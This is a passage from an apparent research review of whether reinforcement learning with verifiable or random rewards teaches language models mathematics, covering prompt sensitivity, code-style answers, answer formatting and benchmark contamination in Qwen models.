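Even with this reply, random rewards have no way to teach arithmetic. Practice improves calculation when the learner gets feedback on which attempts went well, as a chess program does from the rules when it plays against itself. Random rewards don't provide that feedback. Suppose the checker used a false arithmetic in which 2 + 2 = 5. By Mao and colleagues' proof, random-reward training would still produce the same model. If that model has improved at true arithmetic, the starting model, the training questions or the update procedure must explain why it improved in that direction.

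The information argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that random rewards cannot be the source of the model's preference for right answers. The base model may still have been unable to solve the problems within a reasonable number of tries. Training might strengthen a weak preference for correct steps until the model writes solutions it would almost never have written before, which would count as learning under the definitions used here.

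The proof also doesn't apply if someone uses the correct answers to choose among runs. Mao and colleagues exclude this from their formal definition, but several of their most striking results are the best of 8, 16 or 32 runs. Their average gains are therefore better evidence of what random rewards do.

### The gains are recall or errors of measurement

*Reasoning or Memorization?* investigates the contamination explanation, that Qwen's training text included MATH test problems with their solutions. If so, the base model may store many of the answers without reliably producing them. Training that makes the model more confident could then bring them out, and random rewards might be enough.

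*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which corrupted rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall, and identifies network layers involved in the switch. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. That criterion would also include questions the model had learned to solve, so by itself it can't show how much of a gain is recall.

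Recall and surfacing both trace the gain to something the model stored before RLVR, but only surfacing predicts a gain on new problems, because it holds that the model stored methods rather than answers. An intermediate case is also possible. Interconnects suggests that Qwen's developers may have trained it on MATH questions with the numbers changed. The model would then have practised on near copies of the test without memorising the test itself, and its score would overstate how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

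Chandak, Goel and Prabhu focus on measurement. They compare the scores in papers on RLVR with the model developers' own figures and with standardised evaluations, and try to work out what went wrong where they disagree. Shao and colleagues' paper is the first on their list. A gain is the final score minus the starting score, so a poor prompt or a marking program that misses correct answers can create a gain by making the starting score too low, even if training only improves how the model presents its answers.

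Chandak and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a model with better "reasoning abilities" after reinforcement learning should beat the same model before reinforcement learning when the earlier model gets a few worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Such prompting requires no further training. They concede that the comparison is not fully fair if the trained model gets no examples, but it is a reasonable standard for a claim about reasoning.

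### Training with true rewards builds new skills

Someone can believe that true rewards teach mathematics without believing that random rewards do. Zhilin Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that trained on one problem, argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR can create abilities by making existing ones more reliable. They place Yuan and colleagues (2025) on the same side, as holding that RLVR gives models new skills at combining steps.

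Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a fully correct solution is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024

or about 1 in 400. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of a correct solution becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, about 1 in 6. Each step improved by a factor of a little over two, and the whole solution became about 70 times more likely.

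Zhilin Wang and colleagues define ability by success rates on individual problems. They count a problem as beyond the model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate still plausible after 128 straight failures. They count it as within the model's ability if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one success in eight attempts. In the example, the problem moves from the first category to the second. Wang and colleagues accept that RLVR may add no new knowledge, but they think the model gains the ability to combine known steps reliably.

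Yue and colleagues could describe the same example as surfacing. At 0.24% per attempt, the untrained model has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, but a 92% chance in 1,024, which they consider a realistic number. The two teams would disagree about whether the untrained model had the ability, even though they would accept the same probabilities.

Longer solutions strengthen the case for new skills. If the untrained model had a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely to find with a reasonable number of samples. At 95% per step, the success rate would be 36%. These figures still assume that steps are independent. A model that corrects its mistakes would do better, while one that misunderstands the problem at the start would probably fail even if it calculated well.

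Zhilin Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation for why base models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts. RLVR maximises the average reward, so it can improve performance on common kinds of problem while worsening it on rarer ones. A trained model could then solve some problems that the base model never solves, but lose the ability to solve others and solve fewer in total. Comparing the totals would hide the new skills, so the models have to be compared problem by problem.

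The scale of training may also matter. Interconnects quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who points out that reinforcement learning taught programs to play Go and chess better than any human. He sees nothing in the method that prevents language models from gaining new knowledge in the same way. Lambert guesses that OpenAI used 1–3% of o1's total computing on the stages after pretraining, and 10–30% of o3's. These proportions don't show what either model learned, but if they are even roughly right, short academic runs are poor evidence about the largest ones.

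### The outcome depends on how close the model already is

The fourth explanation is that reinforcement learning may bring out existing abilities in a model at one stage and teach the same model new ones at another. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, say that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. This is the old problem of exploration in reinforcement learning, where a learner has to happen to try a good action before a reward can reinforce it.

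Mao and colleagues ran the same short RLVR training on OLMo 2 7B at different points in its development. On synthetic arithmetic problems, they distinguish three stages. Early in pretraining, the model is "dormant" and gains less than one point on average from either correct or random rewards. By the end of pretraining, it is "receptive", gaining 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. Shortly after mid-training begins, it is "autodidactic" (self-taught), and random rewards add 26.8 points.

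The last stage is not very stable, despite its name. Four of the eight runs produced most of that 26.8-point average. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Closeness also depends on more than the current score. Mao and colleagues trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same stored answers, with the same coin flips deciding the rewards, and the later checkpoint gained more on average. With one set of answers, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many wrong answers happen to be rewarded. That number was the same for both checkpoints, so the explanation cannot account for the difference by itself.

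This explanation risks being circular. If the only way to find out how far a model can improve is to train it, then saying that it improved because it was close to the task explains nothing. Clay and colleagues' version is easier to test, since anyone can estimate a behaviour's probability by sampling the base model before training. Mao and colleagues' version needs a similar measurement before training. They also don't settle what the gains from random rewards consist of, and mention that the model may simply have found a better way to produce answers.

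### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations make different predictions in six cases. Their proponents have stated some of them, and the rest follow from their arguments. "Clean" means the model cannot have seen the test problems during earlier training.

| Case | Surfacing | Recall or mismeasurement | New skills | Closeness to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards on a clean test | Gains if the model has a useful habit to strengthen | No gain beyond answer format | Little or no gain; true rewards do clearly better | Gains only if the model is already close |
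| Model family with no memorised test problems | Gains if pretraining taught a useful habit | Recall gains disappear | Gains from true rewards | Gains vary between checkpoints of one family |
| Best prompt without training | Matches much of the gain | Removes measurement errors, but may not bring out recall | Matches only the formatting part | Matches more of the gain in models closer to the task |
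| Many samples from the base model | Solve nearly everything the trained model solves | Match the trained model on clean problems | Miss some problems the trained model solves | Predict how well training will work |
| Tasks on which the base model scores zero | Score stays at zero | Score stays at zero on clean problems | Score can rise if the model knows the separate steps | Score stays at zero unless easier problems lead up to the task |
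| Tasks in another subject | Gains where pretraining covered the subject | Gains only from format or leaked questions | Gains where the subject needs the trained skill | Gains where the model was already close |

The first two cases are the best tests of recall. If random rewards still produce a large gain on a clean test, memorised answers can't explain it, though better formatting might. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the test may be too hard, as AIME 2025 may have been.

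Prompting is the easiest test, but the result depends on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. The team found that prompt by trying alternatives, and picking the best of many prompts by test score inflates the result, just as picking the best checkpoint does. A fair comparison would use one set of problems to choose the prompt and another to measure the score.

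Repeated sampling is the most direct way to test whether reinforcement learning brings out existing skills or teaches new ones, provided that both sides agree on the number of attempts beforehand. Problems the base model never solves allow an even stronger test, but which problems those are also depends on the number of attempts. Since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its rollouts fail, the experiment has to train on easier, related problems and test on the ones the base model could not solve.

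Gains in a subject other than the one trained on are the least useful evidence for choosing among the explanations, because all four allow them. For example, the ARC gains after training on a single problem fit any of the four, and that experiment had no random-reward control.

### Different explanations for different runs

Different results may have different explanations. Surfacing could explain the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math, while a much longer run with true rewards on another model could teach new skills. A badly chosen prompt can exaggerate the gain in either case.

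More than one explanation could apply within a single run. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true rewards, code reasoning became much more common at first, then gradually declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. They interpret the decline as a sign that the model was learning real knowledge from the rewards. If so, the run may have first brought out an existing habit and then taught the model something new.

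True rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and random rewards by 21.4. The 7.7-point difference measures how much better the true rewards worked, but the amount they taught the model could be larger or smaller, because the two runs may have reached their scores in different ways. For example, one model may write code to solve a problem that the other has learned to solve in words.

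## How much of the gain comes from prompts, answer format and code-style working

Reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 70.8%. Both scores depend on the prompt and the grading method, and the first can change by 15 points or more before any reinforcement learning.

### Starting scores that are too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in 2025 that many starting scores were too low. They examined seven papers that had drawn wide attention on social media, including the random-reward paper, the one-problem paper and three papers that rewarded a model for being confident in its own answers. In most of the seven, the untrained model scored well below the figure that Alibaba or an independent standardised evaluation gave for the same model. In quite a few, the trained model also scored below that figure. Such a paper shows a large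 gain from training, even though the untrained model with better settings would have scored higher than the trained one.

They mean ordinary settings. The prompt should have the right format, and the marking program should recognise a correct answer however the model writes it. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, should be the one the developer recommends. So should the limit on answer length, because a model that runs out of room before its final answer gets no credit. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question, shows a base model what a finished answer looks like.

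Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the models, so their account of what went wrong in each paper is partly guesswork. The two sets of scores they use for comparison were also measured differently. Alibaba's come from few-shot prompts, while the standardised evaluation gave the models no examples. For a trained model tested without examples, scoring below the standardised figure is therefore a more serious problem than scoring below only Alibaba's. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release the trained models and the models' answers to every test question with future papers, which would let others check the marking.

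In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post released with their full paper in June 2025, Shao and colleagues accept that papers may report different starting scores for the same model, which makes the absolute numbers hard to compare. They also say that their results hold under several prompts. If so, the gain is not limited to one badly chosen prompt, but its size can still depend on the prompt.

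### Filler text and the chat template

The post also shows how much the starting score depends on the prompt. The irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points was mock-Latin placeholder text. The model scored higher with it than with Alibaba's default prompt or two prompts from other research groups, one of them from the standardised evaluation that Chandak and colleagues used as a reference.

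Adding those points to 49.4% gives an untrained model a score of about 68.8%. From that baseline, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to two, which is within sampling error on 500 problems, and the gain from true rewards from 29.1 points to just under ten. The comparison is biased against training, because the team found the filler by trying out prompts, while the trained models answered with the default one. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to the random-reward score with no change to its parameters.

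*Reasoning or Memorization?* traces part of the trouble to the chat template, the fixed markers that present a question as a message in a conversation. Models learn these markers during instruction tuning, which base models have not had. The team tested Qwen and Llama models with and without the official template, using both greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, and an average over 16 sampled answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both scored much lower with the template.

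The team made these measurements after repeating the random-reward experiment with the same set-up as Shao and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved in that experiment, but mostly only to the level it had reached before this training with greedy decoding and no template. On this evidence, much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. The instruction-tuned version gained only marginally, which fits this explanation because it was already adapted to the template. However, it had also been through other training, and Shao and colleagues found that models that have already had reinforcement learning gain little from almost any reward.

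The paper also takes the return to the no-template score as a sign that the model was recalling memorised answers. The template result can't show that by itself, because a model that lost points to an unfamiliar format could return to the same score by recovering either memorised answers or a sound method.

### Published scores measured again

A gain also looks larger if the final score is too high. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated seven published models trained with RLVR, using the same answer checker and family of prompts for all seven and averaging 32 attempts at each question. The table gives the results on AIME 2024.

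| Model | Developers' score (%) | Re-measured score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Six of the seven scored lower than their developers had reported, and the average difference across all seven was 5.2 points. The pattern is weaker on other tests. Across all 14 comparisons, on six mathematics tests, the developers' score was higher in eight and lower in six, and it was 2.2 points higher on average. The Nemotron model's reported score was 8.7 points too high on one test and 6.4 points too low on another.

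Tu and colleagues give several reasons for the gaps. Developers average over different numbers of attempts, and some report majority-vote scores while others report single attempts. Prompt templates and versions of the test sets also differ, and there is often no record of which ones a developer used. On the AIME, which has 30 questions, changing the random seed and sampling settings can move a score by three to five points. Only three of the seven differences in the table are larger than that. Tu and colleagues therefore present the comparison as evidence that scores are sensitive to how models are evaluated.

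The re-evaluation covers only trained models, so it does not measure how much each one gained from training. To measure that, Tu and colleagues want the untrained and trained models to have the same number of attempts, with the same settings, over at least three random seeds. They also want papers to report how accuracy rises with the number of attempts.

Outside mathematics, a model can also score higher without knowing more, by answering questions it used to leave unanswered. On a set of factual questions, an instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left 1,136 unanswered, while a comparable model trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, the instruction-tuned model was right 12.5% of the time and the reinforcement-learning model 10.0%. Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, since a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's solutions,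 without reinforcement learning, left 102 unanswered. By contrast, the larger DeepSeek R1 left far fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3 and was also more accurate on the ones both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%).

### Answers written as code

Prompts and templates change how a question is presented to the model. Shao and colleagues found that most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contain program code.

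One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short Python program that applies the distance formula, gave the program's output as 10.816653826391969, and then answered 3√13. The program never ran, so the model had predicted the output token by token, correctly to 14 decimal places.

Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model's pretraining data included many mathematics solutions that use code. The model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, but it stopped using code when they rewrote a question around a different story. Its use of code therefore seems tied to the wording of certain kinds of question.

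They counted an answer as code reasoning if it contained the word "python". Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 did. Of those answers 60.9% were right, compared with 28.0% of the answers in words alone. The first version of the paper also prints 35.0% for the answers in words, but only the lower figure agrees with the model's overall score:

0.650 × 60.9% + 0.350 × 28.0% = 49.4%

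With 35.0%, the total would be 51.8%. The same calculation gives the reported overall scores of the other three models for which the paper provides these figures. The 35.0% is probably a mistake, since it is also the share of answers without code.

Training with corrupted rewards made code more common. With the format and wrong-answer rewards, its share reached about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly, eventually to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed as it was and only the mix had changed, the score would have become

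0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% = 59.5%

This is a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half of the 21.4 that random rewards added.

The calculation assumes that code would work as well on the problems the model used to answer in words as on those it already answered in code. If the model had been using code mainly on easier problems, the switch would raise its score less. Shao and colleagues' breakdown of the random-reward run after 150 steps, when the total gain was 15.6 points, can be used to check this assumption. The table sorts the 500 test problems by the style of the answer before and after training. Some of the group sizes printed in the paper's chart do not add up, so the counts here are the ones that fit its percentages and totals.

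| Style before → after | Problems | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code → words | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Words → code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Words → words | 33 | 15 | 31 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 |

The model solved 69% of the problems it switched from words to code, compared with 60.9% of those it had worked in code before training. So the problems it had worked in words were not harder to solve in code, and the estimate of 10 points is probably too low. With a 70% success rate on the switched problems, the same calculation gives a gain of 12.8 points, about 60% of the total.

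These switched problems account for 64 of the 78 additional correct answers. The model did slightly worse on the 268 problems it worked in code both times, so there is no sign that random rewards made it better at working in code. A change of style can't explain the improvement on the 33 problems it worked in words both times. Shao and colleagues present code reasoning as a case study and do not claim that it explains everything. They say training can also change the model's tendency to repeat itself in some answers.

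Averaged over the different rewards, problems that moved from words to code produced 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain and 78.7% of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B moved from code to words instead. Before reinforcement learning, it used code in 92.2% of its answers, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it dropped the code. Its code answers were initially right 39.9% of the time and its answers in words 61.5%. The 61.5% comes from only 39 answers, possibly to easier questions, but the improvement after the switch suggests that code was the worse style for this model.

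### Forcing the code and forbidding it

The link between code and accuracy could still be a coincidence, so Shao and colleagues changed the amount of code directly. They made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training.

| Model | MATH-500 before (%) | With the Python sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
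| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 21.4 | 18.6 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding one sentence to the prompt to make the model work in code produced 70% as much gain as training with random rewards. If the model did as well as before on the problems it already worked in code, it solved about 71% of the others, close to the 69% in the random-reward run. The same sentence cut the Llama models' scores by more than half. They had not been using code before, and they evidently solved problems less well with it than with their usual method.

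The one-problem experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training it on a single geometry problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Starting its answers with the Python sentence raised the score from almost the same baseline to 60.4%, nearly two thirds of that gain. The fraction is rough because the two teams' set-ups differ. But changing how the answer begins was enough to produce most of a gain that had looked like broad generalization from one problem.

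Shao and colleagues also trained the models with a reward based only on whether the answer contained the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much from this training as from the Python sentence, while other models improved little.

The reverse test was to forbid code. The team combined their earlier rewards with a second condition, so that a rollout earned a reward only if it met the original rule and contained no Python. The effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on the original reward:

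- With the format reward, the gain disappeared. For this reward, then, the increase in code seems to have been the main source of the improvement.
- With the wrong-answer reward, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as it had before. On the harder AMC and AIME problems it still gained, but less.
- With true rewards, the model still improved, which fits the earlier finding that its accuracy in ordinary language rises during such training.

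Code was therefore enough to produce a large gain, but the model did not need it for every gain. Code alone does not easily explain the wrong-answer result, and Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers also encourages other useful habits, such as less repetition. The test can't settle the purely random case in the same way, because limiting random rewards to answers without code would favor plain language, so the rewards would no longer be random.

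Two models did better when the reward excluded code. OLMo 2 7B SFT, which wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, had got worse with the format and wrong-answer rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points when those rewards also excluded code. It was one of the models on which corrupted rewards had seemed not to work, partly because those rewards did not discourage it from writing code, which worked poorly for it.

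By the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues stated plainly that strengthening a model's habit of working in code can raise its scores without teaching it new reasoning skills.

### Right answers without the answer tag

A correct answer scores nothing if the marking program can't find it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured correctness and format separately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a reward that required the right number inside an answer tag or a box. They then measured strict accuracy, which counts only right answers in a valid tag or box, and lenient accuracy, which counts any right answer, including a bare number at the end. They also measured the tag rate, which is the share of answers in a valid tag or box, whether right or wrong.

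Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to. The team trained one autoencoder, with 12,288 features, on activity from the untrained model and all the later checkpoints together. Each feature therefore kept the same meaning throughout training, and they could track how its strength changed.

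Only about ten features changed substantially, most of them near the model's output. Features that respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols that enclose mathematical notation grew stronger, while those that respond to connecting text and to the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

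To test whether these features affect the score, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the untrained model's internal activity as it wrote. They did this at a layer near the output, without changing any parameters.

| Measure | Untrained (%) | Untrained, steered (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 5.0 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Lenient accuracy | 27.5 | 33.3 | 30.8 |
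| Tag rate | 9.2 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

The figures are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If so, training added 15 correct answers under strict marking, but only four when correct answers counted in any format. The strict score more than tripled, mostly because the model learned to put its answers in the expected place.

According to the abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain from training, although in these figures the steered model did slightly better than the trained one. The table shows the result for the best of four steering strengths, chosen on the same problems used to measure the result. At the highest strength, the model solved almost nothing. Steering in random directions did not produce a similar peak, so the effect depends on which features the team strengthened.

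The internal evidence also has limits. The autoencoder leaves about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained. The team measured changes only at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, so they could have missed a change in how it calculates halfway through a solution. The tests that remove individual features gave clear results on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but were inconclusive on larger ones.

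The marking results do not depend on the autoencoder, and they recur on other training sets. The team trained five versions of the model, some on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and some on MATH. Strict accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4 to 13 points, while lenient accuracy changed by −2 to +4 points. The version trained only on GSM8K gained 13 points on MATH-500 by strict marking and 3 by lenient marking, so most of its apparent transfer from easy word problems to competition mathematics was a change in how it formatted answers.

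Du and colleagues also compared a trained model with an untrained one that had worked examples in its prompt, as Chandak and colleagues had asked. The untrained model scored 36.0% on MATH-500, the same as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Condition | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Untrained, with examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0 | 61.4 |
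| Trained, with examples | 73.2 | 45.0 |

On GSM8K the examples produced nearly all of the gain from training, 35.2 of 36.4 points. On MATH-500 they produced 9.2 of 25.4. Prompting can therefore account for almost all of the gain from the same training on one test and less than half on another. The examples also lowered the trained model's MATH-500 score by 16 points, so they may have suited that test poorly, and a better prompt might have closed more of the gap.

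Another test used 29 GSM8K problems that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong by greedy decoding and the trained model got right. The untrained model tried each problem 64 times. On average it solved 23.5% of them on a single sampled attempt, 78% within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. These problems were fairly easy for the untrained model to reach by sampling, since it would solve about seven of the 29 if it tried each one once more. The same test would be more demanding on harder problems, where the untrained model rarely succeeds.

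Formatting doesn't explain everything Du and colleagues found. When they removed a small set of features involved in arithmetic from the trained model, lenient accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, while removing a set of formatting features changed almost nothing. Strengthening the arithmetic features in the untrained model recovered only 6 points of a gain of about 34. These features stay active throughout a solution in the trained model but fade in the untrained one. Du and colleagues conclude that the calculation depends on something the model has to keep up as it writes, which a constant push in one direction does not supply.

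Longer training also seems to have improved more than just the answer format. The first run had levelled off because its schedule shrank the size of each update towards zero. The team restarted from that point with a constant update size and trained for 2,000 more steps. Strict and lenient accuracy both reached 40.8%, and 98.3% of the answers had a valid wrapper. Du and colleagues describe the rise in lenient accuracy, from 30.0%, as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

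However, that starting figure probably belongs to the untrained model, because it comes with a strict accuracy of 5.0% and a tag rate of 10.8%, far below the 53.3% that the first run had already reached. If so, the rise of 10.8 points covers all of the training, including the first run. If this test also had 120 problems, the rise amounts to 13 more correct answers, with a sampling error of about 12 points either way.

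## Whether the models had already seen the test problems

Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on tests older than the model but did little on the newer AIME 2025, as we would expect if the model had memorised the older test problems. Alibaba has not published the model's training text, so researchers cannot search it for the problems and have to infer what it contained from the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that the problems they used for reward training come from none of the sources that Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math, but their check does not cover the test problems.

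### Finishing a half-shown problem

The partial-prompt test checks one problem at a time. The tester gives the model only a fixed share of the problem, such as the first 60%, as plain text with no instruction. The model continues the text, always choosing the most probable next token, and the tester compares the continuation with the real ending. A model that has never seen the problem should fail to reproduce the ending, unless the first part gives it away.

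*Reasoning or Memorization?*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, uses three scores. Exact match counts a problem only if the model reproduces the whole ending. ROUGE-L gives partial credit for how much of the real wording appears in the same order. Answer accuracy measures whether the continuation contains the right final answer, whatever its wording, even though the model saw only part of the question.

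One MATH-500 problem asks, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" Given only the words before 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same words, continued with a different question about divisors. Many questions could begin this way, so a model that completes this one exactly has very probably seen it.

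The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. MinervaMath is a set of university-level science and mathematics questions from 2022, and the LiveMathBench questions date from May 2025.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
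| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both Qwen models reproduced many problems from the older contests and none from the two tests released after the models. Given only the first 40% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of MATH-500 exactly. The models could complete almost none of MinervaMath, which is also older than they are, so a test's age alone does not show that a model has memorised it.

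Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 2.4%. This comparison is weak because that Llama model answered only 1.6% of the complete problems correctly under the same settings. Its instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% from the first 60%, which suggests that a model can sometimes guess the rest of a problem. With the shortened problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters of its accuracy on the complete ones, and the instruction-tuned Llama kept about a third.

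The AIME offers better evidence of memorised answers, because a model is very unlikely to guess the right one of a thousand possible answers. Over 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on complete AIME 2024 problems and 14.2% when it saw only the first 40% of each, so it kept about three quarters of its score without seeing most of the question. On AIME 2025 it averaged 6.9% on complete problems and zero from the first 40%. The 14.2% amounts to only about four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, but a model could hardly work out those answers from 40% of the question.

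The chat template lowered Qwen's ordinary scores and also suppressed its recall. In the same 16-attempt tests, the template cut the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.5% to 19.0% when the model saw only the first 60% of each problem. So if training helps a model recover from the template, some of the improvement may come from memorized answers.

### When the test raises a false alarm

Some problem endings are easy to predict. If a problem defines a fraction m/n in lowest terms and has only a few words left, they are probably "Find m + n", and a model can supply them without having seen the problem. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this misleads the test in seven open models, all instruction-tuned or distilled. The control was the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. All seven models were released before AIME 2026, so any success on it is a false alarm. Three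 of them were released after AIME 2025 and might have seen it.

Anand flagged a MATH-500 problem as memorised if the model's continuation scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L. When the model saw the first 60% of each problem, the results depended heavily on how much text was left. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Anand flagged 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Across the seven models, 49% to 73% of flags came from endings of eight words or fewer. A cut at 60% leaves eight words or fewer in 36% of MATH-500 problems, and a cut at 80% does so in 73%.

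This does not prove that the flags on short endings are false, since a model that partly remembered a problem would also reproduce eight words more easily than 25. The AIME control tests this more directly. When models were given the first 80% of each problem, even exact match flagged 8.6% of cases, where a case is one model's attempt at one problem. On AIME 2026 alone, it flagged 6.2%. When models were given the first 40% or 60%, exact match flagged none, but the ROUGE-L threshold still flagged 2.1% at 60%.

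Tu and colleagues reran the test on more Qwen models and described it as a high-precision signal of overlap, meaning that it seldom flags a problem wrongly. Their control fits Anand's warning about long prefixes. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a Llama model reproduced the last fifth of the question exactly in 19.9% of cases, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in 12.5%. They reasonably took this as evidence that Qwen is not unusually good at finishing questions in general. But it also means that the last fifth of a short question is often too little text to test memory well.

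The 54.6% figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more reliable, because it comes from exact match at 60%, which produced no false alarms in the audit. The control may slightly understate the false-alarm rate, because AIME problems tend to be longer than MATH-500 problems, so the same cut leaves more words to reproduce and fewer easy endings. Llama's 3.8% on MATH-500 is a rough estimate of how often a model can complete a problem without much memory of it. Even after subtracting that, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced about half the test.

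Anand also found a signal specific to Qwen2.5. The audit counted a flag as specific to a model only if models from other families mostly failed on the same problem, which removes endings that any model could predict. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still had specific flags on 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% of MATH-500 with prefixes of 40%, 60% and 80%. No model outside the Qwen2.5 pair went above 3.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate barely changed as the endings got shorter, but it should have risen steeply if predictable endings had caused the flags.

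This filter probably also removes some real cases of memorisation. Four of the five models compared with Qwen2.5 were built on base models from Alibaba. If they had memorised the same problems, the filter would have treated those problems as merely predictable.

The audit also found that a model can pass the test even when its base model fails. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after further training on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and the distilled model did so for 2.6%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports a similar drop in Alibaba's later Qwen3 models, from 43.6% for the 14-billion-parameter base model to 7.4% for its post-trained version. Such training makes a model much less likely to continue a fragment of text and more likely to respond to it, so a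 low score after post-training is weak evidence that the model never saw the test problems.

### What further training does to leaked problems

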